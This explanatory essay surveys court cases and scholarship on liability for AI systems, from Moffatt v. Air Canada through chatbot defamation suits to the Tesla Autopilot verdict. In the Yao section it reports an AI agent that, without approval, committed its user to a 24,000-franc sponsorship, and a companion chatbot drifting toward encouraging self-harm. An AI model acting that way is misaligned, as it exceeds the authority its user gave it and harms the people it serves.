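Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The airline's web page showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong. On negligence, Rivers noted that Air Canada had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was accurate, so it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if they had known they would have to pay full price.

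He awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement tickets would have cost. His figures give $670.88, but he made two $10 mistakes in the addition. With interest and fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02.

### Whose carelessness it was

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument is even stranger if taken literally, because it would also exempt the airline from liability for what its human staff told customers.

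Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The false statement was therefore Air Canada's own, and so was the failure to take reasonable care over it. Rivers could have reasoned that companies should be liable for their chatbots' mistakes as employers are for their employees' mistakes, but he did not rely on that comparison. The airline's liability was not vicarious, because it did not have to pay for a wrong committed by anyone else.

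The ruling is weak authority because it comes from a small-claims tribunal, where an employee argued the airline's side. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email exchange among legal academics (Daly, Allan and Low, 2024), Steve Hedley thought the decision analyzed the problem only superficially. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets that the tribunal said so little about why the airline was negligent. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. It might have argued that it had trained and tested the chatbot properly and that the wrong answer did not result from carelessness.

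Sookman also relays a report that Air Canada had not used AI to build the chatbot. If so, the best-known case on chatbot errors concerned an ordinary program, and older law already covered it. In 1972, for example, an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. Courts in such cases reasoned that a computer is its owner's tool, and that any necessary intention comes from the people who program and use it. That reasoning is less convincing for a system that learned its answers from data, since its programmers may not have intended, or even considered, the answer that caused the harm. Rivers's reasoning avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on how the chatbot produced its answer.

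### What vicarious liability requires

If an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt the wrong information on the phone, vicarious liability would have been the obvious basis for a claim. American lawyers call the doctrine *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". The injured person has to show that the wrongdoer was an employee and committed a tort connected with the job. The employer is then liable even if it was careful itself.

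This rule makes practical sense because employers choose their staff, can train them better, can insure against accidents, and usually have more money than the person who made the mistake. These reasons apply at least as well to a company that runs a chatbot, since the chatbot itself has no money to pay damages.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to a chatbot because it requires the employee to have committed a tort. Suppose a call-center worker carelessly misreads the fare policy and gives a passenger the wrong rule. The airline is liable for the worker's carelessness. Now suppose the worker correctly reads out a manual that contains the wrong rule. The worker has done nothing wrong, so there is no liability to pass on to the airline, and the passenger must show that whoever wrote or approved the manual was careless. A claim about a chatbot always resembles the second case, because a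 program owes nobody a duty of care and cannot commit a tort. A court that follows the ordinary rule therefore has to look for a careless human somewhere else.

### Lior's analogy with employees

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, wants courts to apply *respondeat superior* to AI. She uses "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal. In her view, the other popular comparisons, such as those with products, pets and children, all describe the same arrangement, in which something that cannot pay causes harm and the person in control of it pays instead. She prefers the agency comparison partly because people acquire these systems to do work for them, often work that a human agent used to do.

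Her proposal conflicts with the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the 2006 summary of American agency law. According to one of its comments, a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Programs are instruments of the people who use them, and if a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the legal consequences are the same as for any other faulty instrument. Lior points out that the comment describes the situation "at present", which was 2006. She thinks AI has since become more than an instrument and that the rule should change.

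She accepts that an AI system cannot be liable for anything. Strictly speaking, then, the principal's liability is primary, meaning the principal is liable in its own right, rather than vicarious. This difference might matter to the principal even if it doesn't matter to the injured person. An employer who pays for an employee's tort can sometimes recover the money from the employee, and an insurance policy may cover vicarious liability but not primary liability.

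Dropping the requirement that the employee commit a tort has a larger effect than Lior suggests. Suppose a delivery robot brakes gently for a child, and a cyclist following too closely runs into it. A human courier who braked the same way would have done nothing wrong, and the courier's employer would owe nothing. But if the robot's operator is liable for any harm the robot causes, the operator must pay the cyclist. Such liability is much stricter than the employer's liability on which Lior models her rule.

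A court could avoid this by asking whether the robot's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done the same thing. This test suits careless driving or wrong advice, where the standard is objective. If the tort requires intent, the court would again have to choose between attributing an intention to the machine, as Gervais and Nay would sometimes do, and replacing intent with a standard of reasonable care, as Ayres and Balkin suggest.

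It would also have to decide who the principal is. Lior discusses a company that adopts an algorithm and acts on its discriminatory results. She would treat the company as the sole principal if it had a say in what the algorithm measured and could monitor the algorithm. She sees a better case for shared responsibility if the designer fixed the measures in advance. Under this approach, a deployer would have to find out what its supplier had built in, and a supplier that left its customers few choices would carry more of the risk.

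### Employees on a frolic of their own

Employers are not liable for everything their employees do. In *Joel v Morison*, an English case from 1834, a horse-drawn cart hit a pedestrian, and the parties disputed whether the servants driving it were on their master's business. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servants had made a detour while working for him, but not if the driver was "going on a frolic of his own". Lawyers still call a small deviation from the job a detour and a complete departure a frolic.

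The modern American version of this exception depends on a state of mind. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, employees act outside the scope of their employment when they follow an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lior thinks the exception can never apply to AI, because a system has no private business and its principal decides what tasks it performs. On her account, the principal is liable for everything the system does.

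She wrote that in 2020, before companies sold agents that could plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes the opposite view, arguing that an AI system can go on a "computational frolic" by replacing the user's goal with a different one without checking with the user. Liability for what the system does then shifts from the user to the developer, under strict product liability, because the developer designed a system that could abandon its task without any mechanism to bring the user back into the decision.

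An agent can do something its user never wanted without being on a frolic. Yao discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay. The organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

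Yao would have a court classify a case like this by examining the system's log of messages and actions. The court would check whether a human set a goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harmful act, whether the system had permission to take such an action, and whether it requested confirmation before doing anything costly or irreversible. The sponsorship was not a frolic, because it was a way of getting Heyneman into Davos, even if a bad one.

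Yao compares this agent to an independent contractor, who is hired to produce a result and chooses how to do it. People who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so Heyneman would probably not be responsible for how the agent pursued his goal unless he had knowingly given it blanket authority to make payments. A developer or deployer might be liable for letting it commit to large payments without a spending limit or a request for approval. Yao considers a companion chatbot that drifts toward encouraging self-harm, when the user has asked for nothing of the kind, closer to an actual frolic.

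By this test, Air Canada's chatbot was not on a frolic. Its job was to answer questions about fares, and it answered one badly.

Yao's use of logs is sensible because they can show when a system left its task without anyone having to guess what it "wanted". The developer usually controls the logs, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or incomplete. But the analogy omits much of what makes the original exception fair, which is that an employee on a frolic is pursuing a private purpose and is personally liable for the harm. A program cannot pay damages, and its drift is a malfunction rather than the pursuit of a private purpose. The person who put the system to work may have been able to prevent the drift, for example by restricting what the system could do or by stopping it sooner.

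Yao's rule may also leave the victim worse off, because someone harmed by a drifting system has to prove a design defect, and the developer may reply that software is not a product. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China considered whether an AI company must keep a promise that its system made and whether the system was a product. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and its answer described a campus that does not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot's replies repeated the claim and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it turned out to be wrong. After he supplied the university's official admissions information, the chatbot's reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.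 He did, seeking 9,999 yuan from the developer.

Liang lost in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations* (2026). The fullest account is in a Chinese legal newspaper, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026). The court held that the chatbot's promise was not binding. It reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person, so it could neither make a promise of its own nor act as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the chatbot to convey an offer, and had never said it would be bound by what the chatbot generated. The court also found that social custom and business practice gave Liang no good reason to believe the promise.

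Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions another offer like the one Liang received, in which a chatbot told a Chinese security guard it would pay 100,000 yuan to sign up his poetry and proposed a date for the signing. If such promises were binding, anyone who could get a chatbot to promise them money would have a claim against its developer. But the court's reasons leave room for a different result when a company uses a chatbot to make offers, such as a shop whose chatbot quotes prices and takes orders.

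Liang also claimed that the false information itself had harmed him. He might have relied on strict liability if the chatbot had been a product, but the court classified it as a service, so he had to prove fault. The court reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no specific use against which to test its quality, that information is not usually highly dangerous, and that a provider cannot foresee or control every answer. It also worried that strict liability would hold back the AI industry.

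The court then set out what a careful provider must do. It must strictly screen for content the law prohibits and warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with additional warnings when the stakes are high. It must also use industry-standard techniques to make answers more accurate, although it need not guarantee that they are correct. The court found no fault because the developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and next to the chat, and its system looked up documents before answering. According to CTILS, providers of medical or psychological services would have to meet a higher standard.

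Liang would have lost even if the developer had been careless. He argued that he had missed a chance to apply because of the false answer and had spent time and money checking it, but he offered no evidence of any loss. The court also found that the answer had not influenced his decision about where to apply.

The facts explain much of the difference from *Moffatt*. Moffatt spent money because of the answer from Air Canada's chatbot, whereas Liang realized that the chatbot Liang used was wrong. Air Canada gave information about its own fares, which it could check against its policy, while the Chinese developer's system had to answer questions on every subject. Neither decision enforced a chatbot's promise as a contract. But Moffatt still received about as much as if Air Canada had honored the refund the chatbot described, because Rivers measured the loss against the bereavement fare.

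Under the Hangzhou approach, a developer has good reason to display warnings and keep up with its competitors, but little reason to outdo them. Users bear the losses from the remaining errors. That seems tolerable when anyone can look up the answer, as with a question about a university campus, but less so when a user cannot easily check it.

### The clinic with no specialists

In May 2026 a German court went further than Rivers had in treating a chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The case concerned Aesthetify GmbH, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors, both doctors, appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". On April 3, 2025, someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered an appointment. When asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and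 in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man has completed specialist training, and the titles in the chatbot's later answers do not exist in Germany.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, has published the judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm. The association sued under Germany's law against unfair competition, which forbids misleading commercial conduct. Aesthetify replied that the chatbot's answers were not its conduct. It said an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's own texts, which contained no false claims about the two men's qualifications. It also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided its answers.

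The judges accepted that no human had chosen the individual answers but did not think this mattered, because Aesthetify had decided to put the chatbot on its website and could influence its answers. The company proved that it could when, after the association complained, it stopped the false answers by having the chatbot instructed to respond neutrally to questions about specialists and adding a filter that blocked the word. The judges compared the chatbot to an online generator of legal documents, whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated as its operator's conduct in 2021. The generator probably assembled passages that people had written in advance, but it too worked without any human decision in the individual case.

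Aesthetify also argued that it had no duty to prevent errors it could not foresee. The court replied that such duties concern wrongs by third parties, and a company's chatbot is not one. In any case, the judges thought this error was easy to foresee. People considering cosmetic treatment naturally want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and a careful company would have realized that a chatbot might invent the answer. The court left open whether a company would be responsible for a false answer that a user provoked with a loaded question.

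The German judges also differed from the Hangzhou court on how much the public trusts chatbots. Aesthetify claimed that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes and checks their answers. The judges found that general experience did not support this, and thought that many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected its customers to distrust it. No court in these cases relied on a survey of users' beliefs, although those beliefs affect whether a warning is enough and whether reliance is reasonable.

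The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three claims, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each culpable violation, and to pay 260 euros toward the cost of the association's warning letter. It awarded no damages and required no proof that a patient had lost anything. The defendant was the two doctors' company, although DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors themselves as liable. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

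DLA Piper thinks the Canadian and German decisions may show courts "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what chatbots say on their websites. This fairly describes the German order, since the court did not need to find Aesthetify careless. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal did require negligence but inferred it from a wrong answer that the airline had failed to explain, and a company with good testing records might have a better chance of avoiding liability. Both decisions reject the excuse that the chatbot acted independently, an excuse that California barred by statute in 2025.

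HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* notes that nobody setting up a chatbot can foresee every answer it will give, so a company will often learn of a violation only from the faulty answer. But a company can predict many of the questions that matter most to its customers, and both Air Canada and Aesthetify could have tested their chatbots on those questions before launch.

### Mobley v. Workday

Agency law is easier to apply when the alleged agent is the company that sells the software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in a federal court in California, alleging discrimination based on race, age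 and disability.

American laws against discrimination at work mainly bind employers, and Workday was not going to employ Mobley. But these laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers. He had alleged that they handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, deciding which applicants to reject and which to move forward. The argument would have been weaker if the software had only applied criteria that the employers set. Lin rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it finds workers for employers.

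The Restatement's rule that a program cannot be an agent does not prevent Mobley's claim, because Workday is a corporation, which can act for others, owe duties and pay damages. Its software is the tool it uses to do the work. Mobley also uses agency in an unusual way, to hold the agent liable. Plaintiffs normally invoke it to hold the principal liable when the agent cannot pay.

Lin dismissed the claims that required intentional discrimination, finding that Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to treat applicants worse because of their race, age or disability. In American discrimination law, knowing that a practice disadvantages a group is generally not the same as adopting it for that purpose, so even a vendor that had seen statistics showing such a disadvantage might lack the necessary intent. The court could not rely on the software's intent instead, because the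 law does not recognize software as having any.

The claims based on discriminatory effect, known as disparate impact claims, went forward because they do not depend on anyone's purpose. The US Supreme Court recognized this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a power company required a high school diploma and test scores that kept out many Black workers and had not been shown to relate to job performance. A claimant must identify a particular practice and show that it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The employer can defend the practice in a race case by proving that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, or in an age case by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Mobley alleged that Workday's screening tools were such a practice, and Lin thought his many rejections, some at odd hours, made it plausible that an automated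 system was screening him out for reasons other than his qualifications.

Like the scienter rule for dogs, a rule that covered only intentional discrimination would give a vendor little reason to check whether its tools reject older applicants more often than younger ones. If the vendor can also be liable for discriminatory effects, it has a reason to look for disparities and correct them, because an unexamined one can be expensive.

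In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and were denied employment recommendations. Workday objected that its customers use the software in different ways and that the group could be enormous, since by its own account employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin held that the applicants shared the important question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged people over 40, and that the size of the group was no reason to withhold notice from them. In July 2025 she ruled that the collective also included people whose applications had gone through HiredScore, a set of AI screening features that Workday had acquired. These rulings decided who could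 join the case, but Mobley still had to prove that the software had the effect he alleged.

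## False statements by chatbots and the need to prove fault

Derek Mobley could continue his case against Workday because American discrimination law allows claims over discriminatory effects that nobody intended. A public figure defamed by a chatbot cannot rely on a similar rule. Defamation is the tort of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement, and in the United States a politician or celebrity who sues for it must prove that the speaker knew or suspected the statement was false.

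### The actual malice rule

The rule comes from *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement by supporters of Martin Luther King Jr. that got several details wrong about how police in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The US Supreme Court reversed, holding that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The term has little to do with spite. The Court later extended the rule to other public figures and explained that a reckless speaker is one who actually had serious doubts about the statement, so someone who carelessly believes a false story is not liable.

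The reason is the fear of self-censorship that also shaped *Counterman*. People who had to pay for every factual mistake would keep quiet about things that are true but hard to prove. The Court accepted that, as a result, some people with damaged reputations would get no compensation.

Private persons usually have to prove less fault than public figures. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Court reasoned that private persons have not sought public attention and have fewer chances to answer a falsehood publicly. It let each state choose the standard for them, provided the state required some fault, and most states chose negligence. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 over false AI-generated statements about a nonexistent lawsuit by an attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. If the court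 treats the company as a private figure, it may only have to show that Google was negligent.

*Sullivan* also held that when the defendant is an organization, actual malice depends on the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication. The *Times* had articles in its files that contradicted parts of the advertisement, but that did not prove what those people knew. Adding together what several employees knew is not enough. A claimant can usually find the newspaper editor who approved an article, but nobody at a chatbot's developer reads an answer before the chatbot gives it.

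### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, used ChatGPT while writing about a lawsuit that a gun rights group had brought against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT correctly summarized passages that he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it generated a warning that it could not open the link, then a summary of a nonexistent lawsuit accusing Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the real case, and Riehl did not publish the claim.

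Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In January 2024 the Gwinnett County Superior Court let the case proceed in a one-paragraph ruling (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*). On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason decided for OpenAI without a trial. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that represented OpenAI, describes the grounds for her decision as independent, so Walters would have had to overcome all of them.

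Cason first held that the output was not defamatory. She asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Riehl also admitted he had not believed the summary, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) notes.

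The second ground was that Walters could not prove fault, even negligence, because he had no evidence of what a reasonable company in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He came close to arguing that releasing any system that makes false statements is negligent, which would have made OpenAI liable for every false answer no matter how hard it had worked to prevent errors.

As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice. He argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could invent facts and marketed it as a research tool anyway. Cason answered that he had no evidence "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" this output would probably be false, as quoted by a Delaware judge who later examined the decision in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She therefore examined what people at OpenAI knew, and she required knowledge about this particular answer. Similarly, courts do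 not call a newspaper editor reckless for publishing a paper while knowing that some of next year's articles will contain mistakes.

But an editor can read an article and have doubts about it, whereas nobody at OpenAI had seen the summary, so nobody there could have doubted it. Applied this way, the rule makes it almost impossible for a public figure to win a lawsuit over the first false statement a chatbot generates about them.

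Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He conceded that he had lost nothing, and without actual malice the court would not presume a loss.

The facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI, since the only known reader was a journalist who checked the claim and rejected it. A trial court's ruling also does not bind courts elsewhere. The law professor Eric Goldman calls the case bogus but also criticizes the order. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, he warns that measuring a company against industry standards leads to expensive disputes about what the industry is and what its standards are. He also reads Cason as implying that a company that takes steps against invented answers cannot have acted with actual malice. That would go too far, because a company can work hard to reduce errors in general and still ignore a letter about one of them.

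### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google ignored his letters. In December 2023 he complained on X that the company's chatbot Bard had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him and wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025, the second sent on August 12. He is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly generated between August 14 and October 17. They include accusations of rape, a conviction for assault, and abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist.

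On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She thought it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods and reached the people at Google responsible for policing its AI's output, and that those people had done nothing. If Starbuck can prove this, he will have shown that people at Google knew about the falsehoods.

Google relied on *Walters*, but in that case Cason had evidence of exactly which warnings Riehl saw, and Google's warnings were not yet in evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

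Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI generated an admission that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics the company's executives dislike, and that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the system a habitual fabricator and then rely on what it generated. Adams was unwilling to rule out, before any evidence was available, that the tool could examine its own programming. The argument is weak because a language model can generate a false confession as easily as any other false statement, particularly if the user's questions invite one. Google's internal emails should be much better evidence of what its staff intended.

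The ruling differs from *Walters* only in that the claimant is still in court. Walters also got past this early stage before he lost. In Delaware, a claimant at this stage needs only a possible case, but Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than most civil claims require.

A company could also evade a rule that depends on complaints by arranging for them never to reach anyone who could act on them. American courts limit this by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual malice. They may find it harder to decide how much one complaint covers. A letter about a false rape accusation does not give Google's staff knowledge of a later statement that Starbuck shot a man in the leg, another of the 22.

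### The German orders against xAI and Google

German courts have not examined what anyone knew before ordering companies to stop spreading a chatbot's false statements. On August 6, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a list on X of German organizations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denies receiving any. On September 23 the Hamburg Regional Court (2025) prohibited xAI from repeating the claim. Because the claim was damaging, xAI had to show that it was true, but the company offered no evidence. The judges thought users would give Grok's posts particular weight because its output described its answers as based on facts. xAI had adopted the posts as its own statements by presenting them on its account.

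The case against Google began in January 2026, when someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI summary above the search results began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The system had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

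The publisher and a subsidiary sent Google a legal warning on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address, so the companies used its online form. Eight days later, a similar summary still appeared. On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

The judges relied on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets people demand an end to an unlawful interference with their rights. Whoever caused the interference must stop it, whether or not they were at fault. The court interpreted the summary as a reasonable audience would understand it, regardless of the speaker's intention. It could therefore decide what the text meant, whether it was true and who was responsible for it without considering anyone's mental state.

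This makes sense because an order of this kind only restricts what Google says in future. It does not punish Google or make it pay for the publisher's lost business, and Google loses little if it can no longer repeat something it cannot show to be true. A claimant who wants damages in Germany must normally prove intent or negligence. Orders against repeating a statement are harder to get in the United States, where courts are reluctant to ban speech in advance and usually do so, if at all, only after a final judgment that the statement is false.

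Google mainly argued that it had only displayed information from other websites. The Munich Regional Court I disagreed, because the summary contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The publishers could not sue those websites over claims the websites had never made, so they might have had no remedy if Google were not responsible. Google also argued that users could check the summary through the links and knew that AI can be wrong. The judges compared users of the summary to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it.

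Part of the judgment supports Ayres and Balkin's view that programs do not need the protection that human speakers have. Some of the statements about the publisher were opinions, which German law protects strongly. The judges gave this protection less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions and they did not express anybody's conviction.

Other German courts have been more cautious. On June 1, 2026, a Berlin court declined to treat AI search summaries as the search company's own statements, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and the judges believed users see the summaries as drawn from other websites. In an earlier case brought by doctors, the court left the question open and refused to issue an order because the error was not serious enough, as heise online's *Lawsuit against Google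 AI* reports.

The Hamburg and Munich orders are preliminary injunctions, so neither conclusively settles its case. The published version of the Hamburg order lists its finality as unknown. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

### Whether reasonable design can replace actual malice

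Ayres and Balkin would let people claim damages without proving that anyone knew a statement was false. They treat a model that defames people as a possibly defective product and would have courts decide whether its design was reasonable.

Walters might have had a better case under this test. ChatGPT generated a detailed summary of a document it could not open. A safer design would have stopped after the warning, and his lawyers could have asked an expert what that would have cost. The proposal changes less for a private person, because negligence is already enough in most states. It would still shift attention from how publishers normally check their facts to the chatbot's design.

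The US Constitution may prevent public figures from using product liability law to recover damages without proving fault. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the preacher Jerry Falwell sued over a crude parody. The jury rejected his defamation claim but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court reversed the award, holding that a public figure cannot avoid the actual malice rule by bringing a different kind of claim. Courts might apply the same reasoning to product liability. Ayres and Balkin can reply that Falwell sued a human speaker, but the chilling effect on developers weakens that reply.

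Even a carefully designed chatbot will make some false statements. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day about real people, and one answer in ten thousand contains a damaging falsehood. If the developer does everything a court could reasonably expect and reduces this rate to one in a million, the number of damaging answers falls from 1,000 a day to ten. The people harmed by those ten would receive nothing, just as pedestrians bear the remaining harm from a carefully run fleet of robots. A German-style order could stop the chatbot from repeating the falsehoods, but only after somebody had found them.

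In product cases, a warning does not usually excuse a manufacturer that could have made the product safer at a reasonable cost. In *Walters*, however, the warnings helped to show that the output was not defamatory. If other courts follow that reasoning, a developer could defeat many claims with a one-sentence warning on the screen, and no judge would have to consider the chatbot's design. The Hangzhou court also counted the warnings in the developer's favor, but Liang, the user who sued there, had at least been able to read them. A person whom a chatbot defames usually never sees the warning, and is protected by it only if people who read the output take the warning seriously.

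Starbuck says that one stranger asked him whether the assault allegations in a Google AI answer were true, and that another believed, because of Google's AI, that Starbuck had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. A court applying Ayres and Balkin's test could treat a warning as one feature of the system's design and ask for evidence of how many readers it stops from believing a falsehood.

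## The Tesla Autopilot verdict and product defects

Courts already routinely judge cars by their design, as Ayres and Balkin propose doing for chatbots that defame people. Nobody disputes that a car is a product, but courts are still deciding whether a chatbot is one. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami had to decide whether driving software was defective in a case where the driver had plainly been careless.

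On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and matches its speed to the traffic ahead. Autopilot is a "Level 2" system, meaning that the driver must watch the road the whole time. It limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62. Then he dropped his phone and reached down to get it. The road ended at a T-shaped intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

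The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what each side accepted about the crash. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that driving safely was his job and that he could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

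The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. About a minute earlier, a message on the screen had warned McGee that cruise control would not brake while he overrode its speed limit. The car continued to steer, and Autopilot shut off about 1.65 seconds before the impact. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also disabled automatic emergency braking.

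### The verdict

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla for defective manufacture, defective design, inadequate warnings and negligent misrepresentation. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims but let the design and warnings claims go to a jury. The misrepresentation claim failed because Florida law requires claimants to have relied on the false statement themselves, and the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

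In August 2025 the jury found against Tesla. It valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides Leon's family at $59 million, a total of $129 million. It held Tesla 33 percent responsible and put most of the blame on McGee, who was not a defendant at the trial. Juries do not explain how they set such percentages, which is one reason researchers have begun to study these judgments in experiments.

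Tesla had to pay only its share of the compensation, 33 percent of $129 million, or $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim, for a total of $242.57 million. Tesla (2025) gave these figures from the judgment when it asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. Electrek reports that the company had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

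### Manufacturing defects and learned errors

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. For example, one car might leave the factory with a crooked camera or a corrupted copy of the software. The claimant has to show only that the car differed from its intended design and that the difference caused the injury, not that anyone was careless or that a better design existed.

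The claimants had no evidence that McGee's car differed from Tesla's plan. They asked Bloom to preserve the manufacturing claim anyway, because experts had not settled whether mistakes in developing AI are manufacturing or design defects. She called this argument "specious". Under Florida law, a manufacturing defect is an error in making a particular item, while a flaw shared by the whole product line is a design defect.

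Learned errors do not fit well as either manufacturing defects or design defects. Engineers train a neural network to recognize vehicles by giving it examples, not by writing down what a parked truck looks like. Training sets millions of numbers in the network that nobody chose individually. Suppose the network overlooks trucks parked sideways at night. The error resembles a manufacturing defect because the engineers meant the network to recognize those trucks, but it also resembles a design defect because every car with that version of the software has the same numbers and makes the same mistake.

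Whether a failure is a manufacturing defect or a design defect depends on what a court regards as the intended design. If the design is the goal, such as "stop for obstacles", every failure to stop departs from it, and the manufacturer is liable even for failures no known method could have prevented. If the design is the trained network, every accurate copy matches it, and a manufacturing claim can succeed only when a copy is corrupted or a part is faulty. Bloom's approach leads to the second result, so someone injured by a learned error would normally have to prove a design defect.

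### Two tests for a defective design

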